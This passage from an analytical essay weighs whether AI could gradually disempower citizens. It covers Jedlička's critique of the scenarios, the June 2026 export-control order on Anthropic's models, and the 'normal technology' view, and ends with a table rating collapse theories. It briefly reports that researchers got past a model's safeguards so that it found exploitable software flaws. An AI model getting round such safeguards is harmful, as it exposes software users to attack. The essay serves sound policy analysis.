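Rebuilding might be easier in one way, because modern knowledge exists in millions of copies, including AI models that people can run on their own machines. Mycenaean Greece lost writing altogether when its palaces fell. But a stored manual can't replace staff who have practised the work, and institutions may have stopped hiring them. The AI case is also worse for self-government because people are less able to leave, and the ability to leave was one of the main things that made rulers bargain.

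### What Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave out

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection, that the gradual scenarios include too little about how people would behave. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Both accounts contain many feedback loops, but in his reading all of them increase the danger. A realistic account would also include feedback that slows the process, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets warm.

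Interpretation is the first thing Jedlička finds missing. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Jedlička argues that when a company dismisses staff, whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI was the real cause.

The American debate in September 2026 illustrates how interpretation can push policy either way. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety fears dominated discussion of AI that month, after a security incident and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. In the same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race for "super intelligence" wins. Fear encourages restrictions, while talk of a race encourages speed. By Sinha's count, such alarm has dominated discussion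 at least once a year since 2023, which suggests that each wave fades.

Jedlička also expects people to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Recent protests against AI include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or freedom because of it.

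These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and textile production continued to mechanise. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed them, so their strike could stop production. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

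Differences between countries are another omission. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States, and that China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. Disempowerment might then happen in only some countries, and one that kept control could be an example to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition pushes countries in the same direction. China's case also shows that a government can have firm control of AI even when citizens don't control the government.

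Some of what Jedlička describes would make disempowerment harder to reverse. Early choices can commit a society for generations, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 set the track width for most new railway lines. He treats such choices as points where history could have gone differently, but a government that has built its tax office around one AI system may find that decision as hard to undo as the choice of a track width.

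He calls his alternative the "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by people's expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because it provokes people to prevent it. He concedes that his framework can't predict when this would happen. He adds that suppressed unrest might strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

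His charge of passivity applies more to *Gradual Disempowerment* than to Kasirzadeh. Her scenario includes riots and resistance to surveillance, although the conflict makes the crisis worse. Resistance can correct a government that has stopped responding to its people, but it can also be the shock that brings down a fragile one.

A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose people's loss of influence grows by a fraction g each year, while resistance reduces it by a fraction r. The loss then grows at the rate

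g − r

and shrinks if r is larger than g. Jedlička complains that the scenarios treat r as zero. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI lowers r by weakening protests and strikes.

Jedlička's own discussion of psychology gives them some support. He cites a 2026 study in which, within days, children formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow attached to AI may defend it. Others may rebel because they feel AI limits their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Nobody has measured which reaction is stronger, so the size of r is unknown, but there is no good reason to set it at zero.

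### The export-control order of June 2026

The United States government has shown that it can still stop an AI company from offering its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic introduced them. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer.

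According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government imposed the restrictions after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find exploitable software flaws. It lifted them on 30 June. Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had approved. OpenAI also agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers for a time.

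The company complied at once with a single government order, which is strong evidence against any claim that AI companies have already escaped state control. It is also an example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing, because officials learned of a danger and changed how a company released its product.

It is much weaker evidence of self-government. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (J. Benton Heath, 2026) argues that Trump's then-new executive order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to avoid ordinary rulemaking and judicial review. The order set up a nominally voluntary system for vetting new models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that the government still hadn't published its framework, so the public didn't know which models it covered. A state that controls AI companies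 through unpublished rules could still become the efficient state that ignores its citizens.

The order was also easy to carry out because the models were only days old, and few institutions can have come to depend on them. Withdrawing a system that hospitals and tax offices had used for ten years would be far more disruptive, and a government might hesitate even if it had the legal power. Anthropic's foreign customers also lost access, though their own governments had no part in the decision.

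Governments have less power over open-weight models, which developers publish so that anyone can run and modify them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, though export controls can still work at some chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. Dangerous uses are therefore harder to stop, but citizens and smaller countries also gain AI that neither a company nor the US government can switch off.

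### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a rival analogy, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important, but they argue that a new technology changes society only after companies have turned it into products and organisations have rearranged their work around it, and that this takes decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

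AI's abilities have grown very quickly since then, as its mathematical proofs show, but its economic effects have so far been closer to what the essay predicted. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could cite average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent. Many public employees had tried AI well before their employers reorganised any work around it.

The two have also changed their emphasis. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling for dramatic institutional change and founding an organisation to study it. They still think that human and organisational change sets the pace, and that existing institutions keep society stable but need serious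 reform.

Much depends on whether AI can do research without people. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those with answers a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which is sensible given how quickly AI has overcome earlier limits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He argues that if AI advances as far as he expects, society can't treat it as a normal technology, and that ignoring the implications will leave people passive.

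Slow adoption would weaken the argument from speed, since governments would have decades to adapt. It wouldn't refute the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which assumes only small steps. The claim that people will work at controlling AI challenges that hypothesis more, because a state that needs human controllers still depends on people. How much this protects the public depends on how many controllers there are and whether they can recognise a mistake.

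AI might also differ from earlier machines by leaving few tasks that employers need people to do. If it does, the history of electrification is no better a guide than the fall of Rome.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about how governments respond in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They wrote this three weeks before the export-control order, which arguably does all three. They would rather governments built resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that if one fails, the others still work.

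But resilience requires ordinary policymaking, and they think the federal government has become so sclerotic that emergency powers look attractive. If they are right, lost capacity can reduce self-government even when no official hands a decision to AI. When a government can no longer pass laws in time, it rules by decree, and its citizens lose the chance to object before it acts.

### How well each theory applies to AI

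The ratings below are judgements. Historical support means how strongly the evidence favours a theory's mechanism over rival explanations. Transfer means how likely that mechanism is to work through AI and reduce self-government, given the differences between past and present societies.

| Theory | Historical support | Transfer to AI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising costs of complexity | Moderate | Weak | The theory fits Rome well, but Tainter didn't compare failed states with similar survivors. AI may lower costs as well as raise them, and the theory mainly concerns capacity. |
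| Elite overproduction | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Turchin forecast rising unrest correctly, but he calculated the size of the elite from wages. AI could displace many graduates, though students change course and young workers have few powerful contacts. |
| Institutional decay | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Insiders and rigid rules do harm institutions, but reform can succeed. Experiments already show beginners learning less when AI does the work, and an office without experts can't correct its systems. |
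| Rulers' dependence on the ruled | Mixed | Strong if AI replaces most workers and soldiers, otherwise weak | Oil probably helps dictators survive, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies. The theory directly concerns people's power over their rulers. |
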